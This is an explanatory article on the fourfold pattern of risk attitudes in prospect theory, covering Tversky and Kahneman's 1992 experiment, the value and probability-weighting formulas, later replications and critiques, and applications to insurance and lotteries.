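# The fourfold pattern of risk attitudes in prospect theory

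## The four attitudes and how the theory produces them

The fourfold pattern describes how people tend to choose between gambles and sure sums of money. They tend to take the gamble when there is a small chance of a gain or a large chance of a loss, and to choose the sure sum when the gain is likely or the loss unlikely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported the best-known evidence for the pattern in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). They also derived it from prospect theory, their account of how people actually decide under risk, which may differ from how they should.

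Their figures for $100 gambles show all four attitudes. By the median answer, a 5% chance of winning $100 was as good as $14 for certain, and a 95% chance was as good as $78 for certain. A 5% chance of losing $100 was as bad as a sure loss of $8, and a 95% chance was as bad as a sure loss of $84.

Decision theorists call a gamble of this kind a prospect, which is a set of possible outcomes and their probabilities. The expected value of a prospect is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 5% chance of $100 has an expected value of $5, so someone who played it thousands of times would win about $5 per round on average. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a person finds exactly as good or as bad as the prospect. A person is risk averse toward a prospect if their certainty equivalent is below its expected value, and risk seeking if it is above.

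Someone who would accept a sure loss of $8 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $100 values that prospect at -$8. This is lower than the prospect's expected value of -$5, so the person is risk averse.

| Prospect | Expected value | Median certainty equivalent | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance to win $100 | $5 | $14 | risk seeking |
| 95% chance to win $100 | $95 | $78 | risk averse |
| 5% chance to lose $100 | -$5 | -$8 | risk averse |
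| 95% chance to lose $100 | -$95 | -$84 | risk seeking |

A lottery ticket is the everyday case of the first row, and an insurance policy of the third.

### The 1992 experiment

Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students from Stanford and Berkeley, about half of them women, who had not studied decision theory in any depth. Each student attended three one-hour sessions several days apart and was paid $25 regardless of their choices, so the outcomes, including the losses, were imaginary.

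The students worked through 56 prospects, 28 with gains and 28 with losses. A computer displayed a prospect, its expected value and seven sure amounts, and the student indicated whether each amount was better or worse than the prospect. The program then displayed seven more amounts, closely spaced around the point where the answers had changed. Tversky and Kahneman defined the certainty equivalent as the midpoint between the lowest amount the student accepted and the highest amount the student rejected. If a student accepted an amount smaller than one already rejected, the program blocked the answer and displayed the problem again.

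The procedure inferred certainty equivalents from a series of choices, so students never had to name a price. The screen showed each prospect's expected value throughout, so a student who valued a prospect at $14 when its expected value was $5 had not simply failed to work out the average.

For gains, 78% of the answers were risk seeking when the probability was 0.1 or less, compared with 10% when it was 0.5 or more. The pattern reversed for losses, with 20% of the answers risk seeking at the low probabilities and 87% at the high ones.

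The pattern also appeared in individual students' choices. All 25 students were mostly risk averse toward likely gains and mostly risk seeking toward likely losses, and 22 of them showed all four attitudes. The other three were risk seeking toward unlikely losses, and one of them was also risk averse toward unlikely gains. Individual answers were noisy, though. Six of the prospects were repeated in another session, and the correlation between a prospect's first and second certainty equivalents averaged only 0.55.

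### Why a curve for money is not enough

Expected utility theory, the older explanation, attributes attitudes to risk to the shape of a single utility curve. A person weights the utility of each outcome by its probability. If each further dollar adds less utility than the one before, the person is risk averse toward gains at every probability and never buys a lottery ticket at an unfair price. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage in 1948, and Harry Markowitz in 1952, tried to explain gambling with a utility curve on which each further dollar adds less utility than the one before over some ranges of money, and more over others.

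Tversky and Wakker (1995), in *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights*, rejected this repair because the fourfold pattern appears over a wide range of payoffs. In the 1992 medians, an even chance of winning $50 was worth $21, an even chance of $100 was worth $36, and an even chance of $200 was worth $76, roughly two-fifths of the prize each time. A bend in the curve at a fixed sum of money would not move up with the prize like this. Because the attitude depends on the probability, Tversky and Wakker looked for the explanation in how people treat the probability scale.

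### The value function and the weighting function

Prospect theory has two curves. The value function assigns subjective value to monetary gains and losses, measured from a reference point that is often the status quo, whereas standard applications of expected utility theory are based on a person's total wealth. The weighting function converts a stated probability into the weight it carries in the decision. The value of a simple prospect is the value of its outcome multiplied by the weight of its probability.

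The value function and the probability weighting function both get their shape from diminishing sensitivity, which means that a change has less effect the further it is from a boundary. For money, the boundary is the reference point. The difference between winning nothing and winning $100 feels larger than the difference between winning $1,000 and winning $1,100, and the same is true of losses. The value function therefore gets flatter further from the reference point in either direction.

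People are more sensitive to changes in probability near impossibility and certainty than to changes in between. Raising the chance of a prize from 0 to 10% makes it possible, and raising it from 90% to 100% makes it certain, but raising it from 30% to 40% only makes it somewhat more likely. The weighting function is therefore steep at both ends and shallow in the middle, so it must lie above the true probability at the low end and below it over the rest of the range.

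Overweighting an outcome means giving it more weight in a decision than its probability, which is easy to confuse with having a false belief about that probability. The students in the experiment could read "5%" on the screen and had no reason to doubt it, but they chose as if the probability were higher.

Tversky and Kahneman fitted formulas to each student's answers and reported the median parameters. For a gain of x dollars the value function is

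v(x) = x^0.88

and for a loss of x dollars it is the mirror image, stretched downward:

v(-x) = -2.25 · x^0.88

The value function flattens because its exponent is below 1. The first $100 of a gain adds 57.5 units of value, and the second $100 adds 48.4. A power function is a natural choice because it makes certainty equivalents grow in proportion to the stakes, as they nearly did in the data. The factor 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency for losses to count more than gains of the same size.

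The weighting function is

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 - p)^c)^(1/c)

with c = 0.61 for gains and c = 0.69 for losses. If c were 1, the weight would equal the probability. The smaller c is, the more the curve bends. At c = 0.61, going from 0 to 10% adds 0.19 to the weight and going from 90% to 100% adds 0.29, but going from 30% to 40% adds only 0.05.

### The four cells worked out

For a 5% chance of winning $100, the weighting function turns 0.05 into 0.132, more than two and a half times the true probability. The value of $100 is 57.5, so the value of the prospect is 0.132 × 57.5, or about 7.6. The sure amount with the same value is 7.6^(1/0.88), or about $10.

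The steps collapse into one line. For a chance p of winning x dollars, the certainty equivalent is

C = x · w(p)^(1/0.88)

and for losses the formula is the same with a minus sign in front and the weighting function for losses inside.

| Prospect | Weight w(p) | Certainty equivalent from the formulas | Median in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance to win $100 | 0.132 | $10 | $14 |
| 95% chance to win $100 | 0.793 | $77 | $78 |
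| 5% chance to lose $100 | 0.111 | -$8 | -$8 |
| 95% chance to lose $100 | 0.850 | -$83 | -$84 |

All four results fall on the correct side of the expected value, and all but the long-shot gain are within about a dollar of the median. The formulas give too low a figure for that gamble, but they can also err in the other direction. For a 1% chance of winning $400, they give about $15, while the median was $12. Two smooth curves with a few parameters cannot match every median, and Tversky and Kahneman described their weighting formula only as a reasonable approximation for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. They wrote that people may greatly overweight a chance closer to zero or ignore it altogether.

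The weighting function alone can produce all four attitudes. If the value function were a straight line, the certainty equivalents would be about $13 for the unlikely gain, $79 for the likely gain, -$11 for the unlikely loss and -$85 for the likely loss. Adding the bend in the value function reinforces the weighting function's effect on the likely gain and loss, moving them further from their expected values, from $79 to $77 and from -$85 to -$83. It partly offsets that effect on the unlikely gain and loss, moving them back toward their expected values, from $13 to $10 and from -$11 to -$8. According to the theory, people buy long shots because the weighting function has the larger effect at low probabilities.

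Loss aversion, the most famous part of prospect theory, plays no role in any of this. Let y be the sure loss that is exactly as bad as a chance p of losing x. Then

-2.25 · y^0.88 = -2.25 · w(p) · x^0.88

and the 2.25 drops out of both sides. It would drop out whatever its size, because both options lie on the loss side of the reference point. Loss aversion shows up in mixed prospects, where one can either win or lose. In the same experiment the median student wanted a possible gain of $202 before accepting an even chance of losing $100. Brown, Imai and colleagues, who gathered 607 estimates of the loss aversion factor from 150 articles, put its mean at 1.955, a little below the 1992 figure. For the four cells the difference is of no consequence.

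### Where the attitude switches

The formulas also fix the probability at which one attitude gives way to the other. A person is risk seeking toward a gain when the certainty equivalent exceeds the expected value:

x · w(p)^(1/0.88) > p · x

The prize x cancels. Raising both sides to the power 0.88 leaves

w(p) > p^0.88

For losses, the same inequality, with the weighting function for losses, is the condition for risk aversion, because a larger weight makes the prospect worse. In both cases the weight must exceed p^0.88, which is larger than p because the value function is curved, so overweighting alone is not enough. At p = 0.05 the threshold is 0.072, and both weights, 0.132 for gains and 0.111 for losses, are well above it. At p = 0.95 the threshold is 0.956, and both weights are well below it.

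The two sides are equal at a probability of about 0.24 for gains and about 0.245 for losses. The students' median valuations agree with this. At p = 0.25, they valued a chance of winning $100 at $25, its expected value, and a chance of losing $100 at -$23.50, which is very mildly risk seeking.

The switch in risk attitude comes at a lower probability than the point where overweighting stops. In *The Probability Weighting Function*, Prelec puts that point, where weight equals probability, at about one third. A 30% chance of a prize therefore falls in a narrow band where people overweight the chance but are, on balance, risk averse.

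How strongly the theory predicts the pattern depends on its parameters, and the 1992 values came from only 25 people. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pools 812 estimates from 166 papers. The averages correspond to exponents of about 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, which make the value function considerably more curved than the 1992 value of 0.88 does. The average for likelihood sensitivity, which c measures, is 0.68.

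With those averages, the 1992 formulas give a value of about $4 for a 5% chance of winning $100 and about -$4.70 for a 5% chance of losing $100. Both are slightly smaller in size than the $5 expected value, whereas the fourfold pattern requires them to be larger. The values for the 95% prospects are $78 and -$79, and the attitudes there are as strong as before. With these averages, the theory still predicts caution about likely gains and gambling over likely losses, but it no longer predicts gambling on unlikely gains or caution about unlikely losses.

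An average over studies that used very different methods may not describe any individual, and the estimates vary a lot with the method. Imai and colleagues found that curvature estimates were about 0.25 lower, and likelihood sensitivity 0.17 lower, in studies that used lists of sure amounts, as Tversky and Kahneman did, than in studies that used single choices between two options. Both differences favour the full pattern. They warn that other differences between the studies, rather than the lists themselves, may explain this. Still, the finding suggests that risk seeking for long-shot gains and risk aversion for unlikely losses are the more fragile pair.

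### Prospects with many outcomes

The 1992 version of the theory is called cumulative prospect theory because it applies the weighting function, w, to cumulative probabilities when a prospect has several possible gains or losses. The original 1979 theory weighted each probability separately, so it could rank one prospect above another that was better in every respect. In the 1992 version, the weight of a gain is w(the chance of doing at least that well) minus w(the chance of doing strictly better), and the weight of a loss is w(the chance of doing at least that badly) minus w(the chance of doing strictly worse).

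Suppose a die pays $2, $4 or $6 if it lands on that number. Each prize has a probability of one in six, but the $6 prize gets a weight of 0.24, the $4 prize 0.10 and the $2 prize 0.08, so only the most extreme prize is overweighted. A prospect with a single prize has no better prize whose weight must be subtracted, so the weight is w(p), as in the four cells above.

### The reflection effect

The fourfold pattern is often confused with the reflection effect, an older finding that Kahneman and Tversky described in 1979. In the reflection effect, people's preference between two prospects reverses when every gain becomes a loss of the same size. For example, someone who prefers a sure $80 to a 95% chance of winning $100 will prefer a 95% chance of losing $100 to a sure loss of $80.

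Reflection compares gains with losses at the same probability, so it does not describe how risk attitudes change with probability. A person who was risk averse toward all gains and risk seeking toward all losses would satisfy it, and the value function alone would produce these attitudes. Many short accounts summarise prospect theory this way. The fourfold pattern adds that each attitude reverses when the probability becomes small, and the theory needs the weighting function to produce this reversal.

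The theory allows exceptions to reflection. If gains and losses had the same weighting function and the same value-function exponent, every preference between two prospects would reverse exactly when gains became losses. But the 1992 estimates of the weighting parameter differ slightly, at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. By Tversky and Kahneman's calculation, a sure gain of $100 is as attractive as a 71% chance of winning $200, and a sure loss of $100 is as unattractive as a 64% chance of losing $200. If the probability is 67% in both gambles, a person with these parameters prefers the sure gain because 67% is less than 71%, and also prefers the sure loss because 67% is more than 64%.

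Prospect theory implies the fourfold pattern within each person's choices, but someone who is unusually cautious about gains need not be unusually bold about losses, because the two sides of the value function can vary independently. In the experiment, students who were more risk averse on one side tended to be more risk seeking on the other at similar probabilities, but the correlation was weak. Tversky and Kahneman thought that earlier researchers, including John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker in 1980, had underrated the fourfold pattern because they looked for strong correlations of this kind in unreliable individual answers and did not find them.

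## Whether people really choose this way

The 1992 figures came from 25 students who gambled with imaginary money. These figures don't establish whether other people show the same four attitudes when researchers ask them in other ways, or whether the attitudes express what people want. One person may value a 5% chance of $100 at $14 because they like a long shot, and another because they find the gamble hard to price and guess too high. Only the first would stand by that value after working the problem through.

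### Choices at one in a thousand

Some of the clearest evidence about small chances comes from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper. They asked 72 people to choose between a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning 5,000 Israeli pounds, well over a typical family's monthly income, and a sure gain of 5 pounds. Both options have an expected value of 5 pounds, and 72% chose the gamble. When the same amounts were losses, 83% chose the certain loss of 5 pounds.

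Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) gave 4,098 people in 19 countries these two choices and 15 others from the 1979 paper. They scaled the sums to local incomes, so an American chose between a 1-in-1,000 chance of $10,000 and a sure $10. The money was again hypothetical. In the pooled data, most people gambled on the unlikely gain and accepted the small sure loss, as in 1979.

The difference between the gain version and the loss version was statistically significant in only 12 of the 19 countries, whereas ten of the study's 13 comparisons replicated in every country. The difference was not significant among the quarter of participants who came from a paid online panel. Across the study, 77% of the effects were smaller than the originals. People outside the 1979 sample do show the two attitudes toward very small chances, but the 1979 figures of 72% and 83% probably overstate how common those attitudes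 are.

People still seek risk on unlikely gains when the stakes are real. In a 1992 study, Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata ran gambles in China with people who could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Participants' certainty equivalent for a 5% chance of winning was about three times the expected value. Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar ratio, $14 to $5, with hypothetical dollars.

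*Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2022) reports a more recent experiment in which people said what they would pay for a gamble's outcome. All four attitudes appeared again. Even at a fixed probability, however, the size of the stakes could change how far a valuation departed from expected value, and in which direction. This is hard to reconcile with the 1992 formulas, in which the stakes cancel out and the probability alone determines the attitude.

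### Pricing tasks and choice tasks

Participants stated prices in Kachelmeier and Shehata's study and in the 2022 experiment, while Tversky and Kahneman inferred prices from lists of sure amounts. All of these are pricing tasks, which are used to find the sure amount that matches the prospect. The evidence for the pattern is much weaker in choice tasks, where people make one decision between a prospect and one sure amount.

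William Harbaugh, Kate Krause and Lise Vesterlund directly compared choice and pricing tasks in *The Fourfold Pattern of Risk Attitudes in Choice and Pricing Tasks* (2010). Their gambles gave participants a 10%, 40% or 80% chance of winning or losing $20 in real money. In the pricing task, participants stated how much they would pay to play a gamble over a gain or to avoid one over a loss. In the choice task, they chose between the gamble and its expected value for certain.

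Ten of the 32 people in the pricing task showed the whole pattern, compared with 4 of the 64 in the choice task. Showing it requires four particular answers, at 10% and 80% for gains and for losses. Someone who tossed a coin for each answer would give all four with a probability of one in 16, so 64 people answering this way would produce the pattern four times on average.

Prices have a bias of their own that looks exactly like the fourfold pattern, so this may not show that pricing tasks detect attitudes that a crude either-or question misses.

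Random answers can produce the fourfold pattern even when they reflect no attitude to risk. If people value a gamble by marking a row in a list of sure amounts from $0 to $25, someone who isn't paying attention and marks a row at random will value it at about $12.50 on average. For a 10% chance of winning $25, that is above the expected value of $2.50, so the person appears to seek risk. For a 90% chance, it is below the expected value of $22.50, so the same person appears very cautious. With losses, the average answer is about -$12.50. That is worse than the expected value of a 10% chance of losing $25, which is -$2.50, so the person appears cautious. It is better than the expected value of a 90% chance, which is -$22.50, so the person appears to seek risk.

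The behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn explained this drift to the middle on the blog Data Colada in 2025. A minority of careless participants can produce it. If four in five participants valued both gains at exactly their expected value and the fifth answered at random, the average valuations would be $4.50 and $20.50, which resemble the fourfold pattern for gains. Medians are less sensitive and would not change in this example, but they also shift once enough people are unsure and lean toward the middle.

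The 10 people out of 32 could have shown the pattern by chance. Suppose someone in the pricing task named prices at random between $0 and $20. Nine-tenths of the possible prices are above $2, the expected value at 10%, and eight-tenths are below $16, the expected value at 80%. The chance of showing all four attitudes is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 52%. The participants were not necessarily guessing, but nobody can tell a taste for long shots from carelessness using a count like this.

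Single choices do not have this problem, because a person who answers at random takes the prospect half the time, whatever its probability. Random answers can shrink a majority, but they cannot create one or make people treat a 10% chance differently from a 90% chance, so carelessness does not explain the 72% and 83% majorities of 1979.

### Taking the lists apart

A price list is a series of choices, so researchers can present the same choices separately and see whether the answers change. Freeman and Mayraz (2018), in *Why Choice Lists Increase Risk Taking*, found that people took more risk when a choice appeared in a list than when it appeared alone. If lists increase risk taking in general, that could explain some of the appetite for unlikely gains in lists, but not the caution about likely gains, which it would weaken.

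Bouchouicha, Wu and Vieider (2023), in *Choice lists and standard patterns of risk-taking*, tested the fourfold pattern by measuring certainty equivalents with lists and also showing every choice in those lists one by one. The lists produced a clear fourfold pattern, but in the single choices people were risk averse for unlikely gains and risk seeking for unlikely losses, the reverse of what the pattern requires. The value function alone would produce these attitudes. Bouchouicha and colleagues question whether prospect theory applies beyond certainty equivalents, which they consider a poor stand-in for most real-world decisions.

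Which sure amounts are offered also matters. Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2020), in *Preference Reversals During Risk Elicitation*, paid 240 people in Britain a flat £1 to make 126 imaginary choices each, one at a time, between a sure amount and a gamble on £400. Half faced only gains and half only losses. For some choices the sure amounts were spaced as in the 1992 experiment, each a fixed multiple of the one before: £1, £2.70, £7.30, £20, £54.20, £147.30 and £400. Five of these are above the £4 expected value of a 1% chance of £400, but only one is above the £396 expected value of a 99% chance. The other choices used evenly spaced amounts centred on the expected value, such as £0.40 to £7.60 for the 1% chance.

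With the 1992 spacing, Kusev and colleagues found all four attitudes. For gains, they classed 31% of valuations as risk averse when the gain was unlikely and 82% when it was likely. For losses, the figures were 68% when the loss was unlikely and 19% when it was likely. With even spacing, about 87% of valuations were risk averse for gains and 21% for losses, whatever the probability. They concluded that the fourfold pattern is an artefact of the spacing.

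That goes too far as a verdict on the 1992 experiment, because Tversky and Kahneman followed their coarse list of sure amounts with a second, closely spaced one, which removes most of the rounding error. Kusev and colleagues left out the second list but kept the midpoint rule for certainty equivalents. At extreme probabilities, the coarse list alone can produce the pattern even when the participant is risk neutral. Someone who values a 1% chance of £400 at exactly £4 will reject £2.70 and accept £7.30. The midpoint is £5, so this person counts as risk seeking. At 99%, the same person rejects £147.30 and accepts £400, the midpoint is about £274, and they count as very risk averse.

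Their evenly spaced choices are harder to dismiss, because noise would have pulled the answers toward an even split and they fell heavily on one side. They also agree with the single choices in Bouchouicha and colleagues' experiment, where people were cautious with gains and bold with losses even when the probability was small.

Most people may have taken the 1-in-1,000 gamble in the 1979 problem partly because its probability is far smaller than the 10% in Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund's choice task. By the 1992 formulas, a 10% chance of $20 is worth $2.96, against an expected value of $2, while a 1-in-1,000 chance of 5,000 is worth about 40, against an expected value of 5. The theory therefore predicts a slight lean toward the gamble in the choice task and a very strong one in the 1979 problem, and noise can easily hide a slight lean. The figure of 40 is only indicative, since Tversky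 and Kahneman did not trust their formula below 5%. A weak effect would also explain only why a choice task shows no effect, not why Bouchouicha and colleagues found the opposite. The size of the sure amount may matter too, since people may care little about 5 pounds when the alternative is a remote chance of 5,000.

### The same pattern without any risk

If people do show all four attitudes when they price gambles, the reason may still have nothing to do with risk. Oprea (2024) tested this possibility in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*.

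Participants saw descriptions of 100 boxes with money in them. In one task, 10 boxes held $25 each and 90 held nothing. Oprea had participants value the boxes under two rules. Under the first, the computer opens one box at random and pays out its contents, so the boxes are a prospect with a 10% chance of $25. Under the second, the computer adds up the contents of all the boxes and pays a hundredth of the total, which is $2.50 for certain. Oprea called this second version a deterministic mirror of the prospect.

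A mirror has the same description as the prospect and takes much the same arithmetic to value, but its payoff is certain. This one is worth $2.50 whatever a person's attitude to risk, so anyone who values it at $5 has made a mistake.

The main experiment had 184 online participants, who valued gains and losses of $25 at probabilities of 10%, 25%, 75% and 90%, using lists of sure amounts in $1 steps. Everyone valued both prospects and mirrors, in random order, and one in five received a bonus that depended on their decisions. Both prospects and mirrors produced the fourfold pattern, which was 97% as strong in the mirrors by Oprea's measure. The median difference between a participant's valuations of a prospect and its mirror was zero in every task.

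People who departed most from expected value in prospects also tended to do so in mirrors. The correlation was 0.62, though this includes two tasks designed to measure loss aversion. Only 14% of participants showed these departures with risk but not without it, as the usual reading of prospect theory implies. Most (59%) showed them in mirrors at least as strongly as in prospects. In another run, 100 people stated prices directly instead of filling in lists, which changed valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did.

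Oprea attributes the fourfold pattern to complexity, meaning the effort it takes to combine a set of amounts and frequencies into one value. People who find this too hard use a rougher method, which leads to the same errors whether or not chance is involved. If so, the pattern is weak evidence of what people want, and Oprea argues that economists should leave it out when they judge which policies make people better off.

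### Did the participants understand the mirrors?

In 2025 Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data and came to nearly the opposite conclusion, which Simonsohn summarised on Data Colada. The participants had answered eight multiple-choice questions, such as how likely a given payment was. Four were about a simple prospect and four about its mirror. Each question had three answers, and anyone who got it wrong tried again until they got it right. Three-quarters made at least one error.

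The quarter who made none behaved very differently from the sample as a whole. Their median valuations followed the fourfold pattern for prospects but equaled expected value for mirrors. They could evidently work out the boxes' average value, and they departed from it only when there was risk.

Banki and colleagues also looked for valuations that make no sense under any theory, such as a higher price for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance. In Oprea's data, 21% of participants gave such answers, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Even among participants who made no comprehension errors, the share was 12.4%, higher than the overall rate in any of the earlier studies.

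Confusion could lead participants to value mirrors like prospects in two ways. Some participants may have mistaken the mirrors for prospects. Three-quarters of Oprea's participants said they had used the same or mostly similar strategies for both. Oprea counts this as evidence of a common mechanism, but people who had missed the difference between the two payment rules would have said the same. Other participants may have been guessing, and guesses in a price list tend to fall near the middle. Guessing would also account for much of the correlation, since someone who guesses in one half of the experiment probably guesses in the other.

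Oprea has responded separately. The two sides agree that noisy answers can look like probability weighting in some experimental designs, and that experimenters have paid too little attention to this. Oprea's article also reports similar results from a run with 113 university students, who had more training and higher stakes.

To some extent, Simonsohn and Oprea are using different words for the same thing. When a person gives up on the arithmetic and points to the middle of the list, Simonsohn calls it measurement error and Oprea would call it a response to complexity. Their real disagreement is about whether participants in earlier studies were as confused as Oprea's. If they were, much of the evidence for the fourfold pattern from pricing tasks consists of mistakes. The strongest part of the critique is that the rates of incoherent answers suggest the earlier participants were less confused.

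### Mistake or preference

Peter Wakker, the decision theorist who analysed the pattern with Tversky in 1995, holds that Oprea's data support probability weighting. There is a good case for this, because the weighting function describes people as too insensitive to differences in the middle of the scale, and ten boxes out of 100 is the same fraction whether the computer opens one box or all 100. Even if the weighting function came from poor arithmetic, it would still predict what people pay for gambles, though it would be a bad guide to what they ought to pay.

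Single choices between mirrors and sure amounts offer a cleaner test, because guessing cannot produce the pattern there. The two such tests so far conflict. Ferdinand Vieider, in a 2023 follow-up that Oprea cites, found that people chose almost identically with mirrors and with prospects. George Wu, one of Oprea's critics, found large differences. In Wu's experiment, as Data Colada reports it, people gambled more readily on unlikely gains than on likely ones, while with mirrors the probability made no difference. Even so, only about half of them took the 10% prospect, so they were less cautious about unlikely gains but not generally risk-seeking.

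Oprea found the same pattern in risky choices and in a related mirror task, where it is plainly wrong, and concluded that it is largely a mistake in risky choices too. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) question this inference. They compared Oprea's method, which they call pattern matching, with two other ways of finding choices that people could improve: checking for specific misconceptions, and asking people how confident they are in their choices. In their experiments on risky choice, the three methods identified different choices as improvable and led to conflicting conclusions about which risk preferences are legitimate. A decision to take a long shot, for example, can count as an error under one method and a genuine preference under another.

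## Lotteries, insurance and lawsuits

Many people buy both lottery tickets and insurance, although both cost more than they pay out on average. These people are paying to take on one risk and to get rid of another, and economists were trying to explain this combination decades before prospect theory.

### Friedman and Savage's curve

Friedman and Savage (1948) explained why people both insure and gamble with a single utility curve for total wealth. *Friedman's Risky Methodology* (Starmer, 2004) explains that this curve gets flatter as wealth rises over some ranges and steeper over others. In their account, people insure against losses that would move them down through a range where the curve flattens, and gamble for gains that would move them up through a range where it steepens.

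The essay *Wobbly Utility* gives the example of Bob, a workman who owns $30,000 and needs another $5,000 for the down payment on a home in a better neighbourhood. Up to $30,000, each dollar adds less utility than the one before, so Bob insures what he has. Between $30,000 and $35,000, each dollar adds more than the one before because it brings the house closer, so Bob will take an unfair bet to reach $35,000. Above that, he is cautious again.

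Friedman and Savage thought that people behave as if they consult such a curve before buying a ticket, even though nobody actually does. They held that the theory should be judged by its predictions, which Harry Markowitz challenged in 1952. Georgalos, Paya and Peel (2018), in *On the Contribution of the Markowitz Model of Utility*, mention two that look wrong. A person in the steepening range would be willing to insure other people at an expected loss, and a wealthy person would bet a large part of their fortune at unfair odds.

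### Markowitz's fourfold pattern

Markowitz measured gains and losses from a person's customary wealth, as prospect theory later did with its reference point. He also asked people informally about a series of choices in which the probability was always one in ten and only the stakes changed. Scholten and Read, in *Anomalies to Markowitz's Hypothesis and a Prospect-Theoretical Interpretation*, report the typical answers:

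| | Small stakes | Large stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | a 1-in-10 chance of $1 rather than a sure 10 cents (risk seeking) | a sure $1 million rather than a 1-in-10 chance of $10 million (risk averse) |
| Losses | a sure loss of 10 cents rather than a 1-in-10 chance of losing $1 (risk averse) | a 1-in-10 chance of losing $10 million rather than a sure loss of $1 million (risk seeking) |

This fourfold pattern differs from the one Tversky and Kahneman reported, in which the attitude depends on the probability. Markowitz explained his with a value curve alone. The curve first steepens and then flattens as gains grow, and it does the same as losses grow. The price of a ticket or a policy changes customary wealth so little that it hardly matters, while the jackpot or the house fire is a large change and matters a great deal.

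The 1992 formulas cannot produce Markowitz's pattern. They give a 10% chance of a gain a weight of 0.186 and value a 10% chance of $10 million at about $1.48 million. They therefore predict that people would turn down a sure $1 million for that gamble, just as they turn down 10 cents for a 10% chance of $1, but very few people would turn down the million.

Scholten and Read traced the fault to the power function that Tversky and Kahneman used for value. A person prefers a 10% chance of 10x dollars to a sure x dollars when

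w(0.1) > v(x) / v(10x)

With the power function, the ratio on the right is 0.132 for every x, so the stakes make no difference. Scholten and Read replaced it with a curve on which the ratio rises with the stakes, such as

v(x) = ln(1 + ax) / a

If a is 0.001, a value chosen only for illustration, the ratio is 0.10 when x is 10 cents and 0.75 when x is $1 million. The ratio passes 0.186 when x is just under $290, and there the person switches from the gamble to the sure amount. The weighting function does not change. In 2014 the same two researchers fitted this version of prospect theory to choices and found that a logarithmic curve did better than an exponential one.

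Markowitz was right about gains and mostly wrong about losses. In Scholten and Read's first experiment, 189 people made choices like those in the table, with sure amounts from 25 cents to $25,000. Three-quarters of them switched from gambling to caution as the gains grew. For losses, most choices were cautious whatever the stakes, and only 20% of the participants showed Markowitz's whole pattern. The sums were hypothetical, and it is hard for people who have never had $250,000 to imagine owing it. Still, Markowitz's curve may describe some people well. Georgalos and colleagues fitted mixtures of his curve and versions of prospect theory to three sets of data, and his curve accounted for 23% to 48% of the mixture.

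To check their method, Scholten and Read also had 255 people choose between a 5% or 95% chance of gaining or losing $100 and the gamble's expected value. The majority choices showed all four of Tversky and Kahneman's attitudes, and 28% of participants showed all four individually, compared with the 6% expected from random choice. Another 569 people gave nearly the same result. These were single choices, so the pattern sometimes holds outside pricing tasks.

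### The answer from 1992

If people overweight small probabilities, the same person can buy both insurance and lottery tickets without having a specially shaped utility curve for wealth. Consider a 1% chance of losing or winning $1,000, which is an expected loss or gain of $10. By the 1992 formulas, a person would pay up to about $26 to avoid the possible loss and would value the possible gain at about $37. If the person feels the ticket price as a loss, loss aversion applies to the price but not the prize, and the most they would pay for the ticket falls to about $15. They can therefore buy both the policy and the ticket at prices above the expected payout, at any level of wealth.

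That typical person may be rare. Scholten and Read simulated four groups with different curves, based on the patterns in their experiments, and gave each the same 1% chance of losing or winning $1,000. The most cautious group would pay $255 for the insurance and $21 for the gamble, while the group that followed Markowitz's pattern would pay $16 for the insurance and $38 for the gamble. If people differ in this way, insurers and lotteries would draw much of their business from different people.

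Friedman and Sunder (2011) made a more basic complaint in *Risky Curves*. They reviewed sixty years of attempts to fit utility curves to people's choices and concluded that none had yet been useful for predicting new choices. For instance, Hans Binswanger measured the risk aversion of more than 100 farmers in India with real bets, but the fitted curves did not predict which farmers would adopt new farming techniques. One of the few encouraging results came from an experiment that Ward Edwards ran with five students in 1955. He predicted their later bets far better than chance, and the curves for probability accounted for most of this success, since the curves for money were close to straight lines.

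### Lotteries

Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Do People Play the Lottery?* puts the odds of winning a jackpot at about 1 in 300 million. Suppose the jackpot is $300 million, so that a ticket has an expected value of $1 if one ignores taxes, shared jackpots and smaller prizes. The 1992 weighting function gives this chance a weight of about 0.0000067, which is 2,000 times its probability, and the ticket is worth

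$300 million × 0.0000067^(1/0.88) ≈ $400

Nobody pays anything like that. If the price counts as a loss, the limit falls to about $160, which is still far more than the few dollars a ticket costs. Prelec's rival formula does even worse, giving the ticket a value of about $118,000 when its parameter is 0.65.

Jackpot odds are far outside the formula's intended range, so the fitted curve fails here, but people may still overweight long shots. If the value function is right, some overweighting is still necessary. To make the ticket worth $2, the weight has to be about 19 times the probability, or 43 times if the price counts as a loss. The formula's weight is too large because the ratio of weight to probability keeps rising as the probability shrinks.

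Sales figures point to a second fault. In *What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?*, Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues (2025) used natural changes in the prizes and prices of American lotteries to study demand. Sales responded more to the expected value of the jackpot than to the ticket price, and did not respond to the second prize. Lockwood and colleagues conclude that this is consistent with probability weighting but not with its standard formulas.

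The 1992 weighting function gives a second prize of $1 million, at odds of 1 in 12 million, a decision weight about 500 times its probability. After accounting for the curvature of the value function, adding a dollar of expected value to the second prize should increase a ticket's appeal half as much as adding it to the jackpot, but buyers apparently care only about the jackpot.

Ticket buyers may not know what the second prize is, since lotteries advertise the jackpot. Or they may be paying for a daydream. A ticket lets its owner spend a few days imagining life with $300 million, and hardly anyone daydreams about the second prize. This enjoyment explains the sales figures about as well as overweighting does. It also explains why many people stop at one ticket, since a second doubles the chance of winning but adds little to the daydream.

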